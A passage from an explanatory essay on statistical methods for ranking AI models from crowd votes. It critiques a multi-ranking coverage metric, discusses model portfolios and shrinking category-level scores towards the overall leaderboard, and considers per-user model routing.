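This comparison is much less impressive than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. Five randomly ordered lists with very large gaps between the scores would together cover about 97 percent of votes, or 1 − (1/2)⁵, since each would assign a high probability to the winner of about half of them. One such list and its reverse would cover nearly every vote.

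The smallest groups are especially likely to produce such lists. Fifty votes are too few to estimate 51 free scores, so the fitted gaps between models can become extreme. With a 65 percent threshold, the algorithm chose rankings for Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese math, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. These probably aren't the five main tastes among Arena's users.

Moondra and colleagues also report that 72 percent of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair. This would happen if every pair split 64 to 36, which could just as easily come from noisy votes as from groups with opposing tastes. The rankings for language groups are better evidence of differing tastes, because the gaps between their scores were much larger than those for randomly formed groups. This suggests that language has a real effect, if the random groups were equally small.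 A fairer test of the portfolio would assign a ranking to each prompt based on its language and task, then check how well that ranking predicts new votes.

The researchers also used the rankings to choose a portfolio of AI models. Three of the global top five were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the greedy algorithm's first five came from four companies. By their measure, ten models chosen this way covered 74 percent of votes, compared with 35 percent for the global top ten. These figures depend on the same 389 rankings, so the same doubts apply. But someone who wants to try five models will probably learn more from five different ones than from a list that includes three versions of the same model.

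### Finer rankings and thinner data

Dividing votes into smaller groups makes each ranking more relevant but less precise. A category with 1 percent of the votes has margins of error about ten times as wide as the full leaderboard's.

Combining a category's result with the overall one is usually better than choosing between them. Suppose A and B are tied overall, and leads in particular categories typically differ from overall leads by about 30 points. In one category, 75 votes on the pair put A ahead by 60 points, with a standard error of 40. The category's result should get a weight of 30² / (30² + 40²), or 36 percent, so the best estimate of A's lead in that category is 22 points. With 7,500 votes, the weight would rise to 98 percent. This works like the regularization described earlier, except that it pulls scores towards the overall ranking instead of zero.

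A ranking for one person is based on even less data. If someone prefers A's answers to B's 62 percent of the time, it would take about 63 of their votes on that pair alone to establish this. Prompt-to-Leaderboard avoids the need for these votes by using the person's past prompts instead, so it can adapt to what they ask about but not to their taste in answers. It could not help the 40 percent who prefer *f* if they sent the same prompts as everyone else. The group-based method of Brodkey and colleagues, which limits the distortion within each group, could help only if it had group labels that correlated with this difference in preference.

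Choosing a model for each user is most useful when tasks differ clearly, as arithmetic and horror stories do, and when the user doesn't need to know which model answered. The choice is harder to check than a public ranking, because the user sees only the chosen model's answer. A public ranking also suits an organisation that has to pick one model for everyone, and outsiders can use it to compare developers by the same standard. People choosing a model for themselves may find a short list of different models more useful than either, because they can try each one on their own work.
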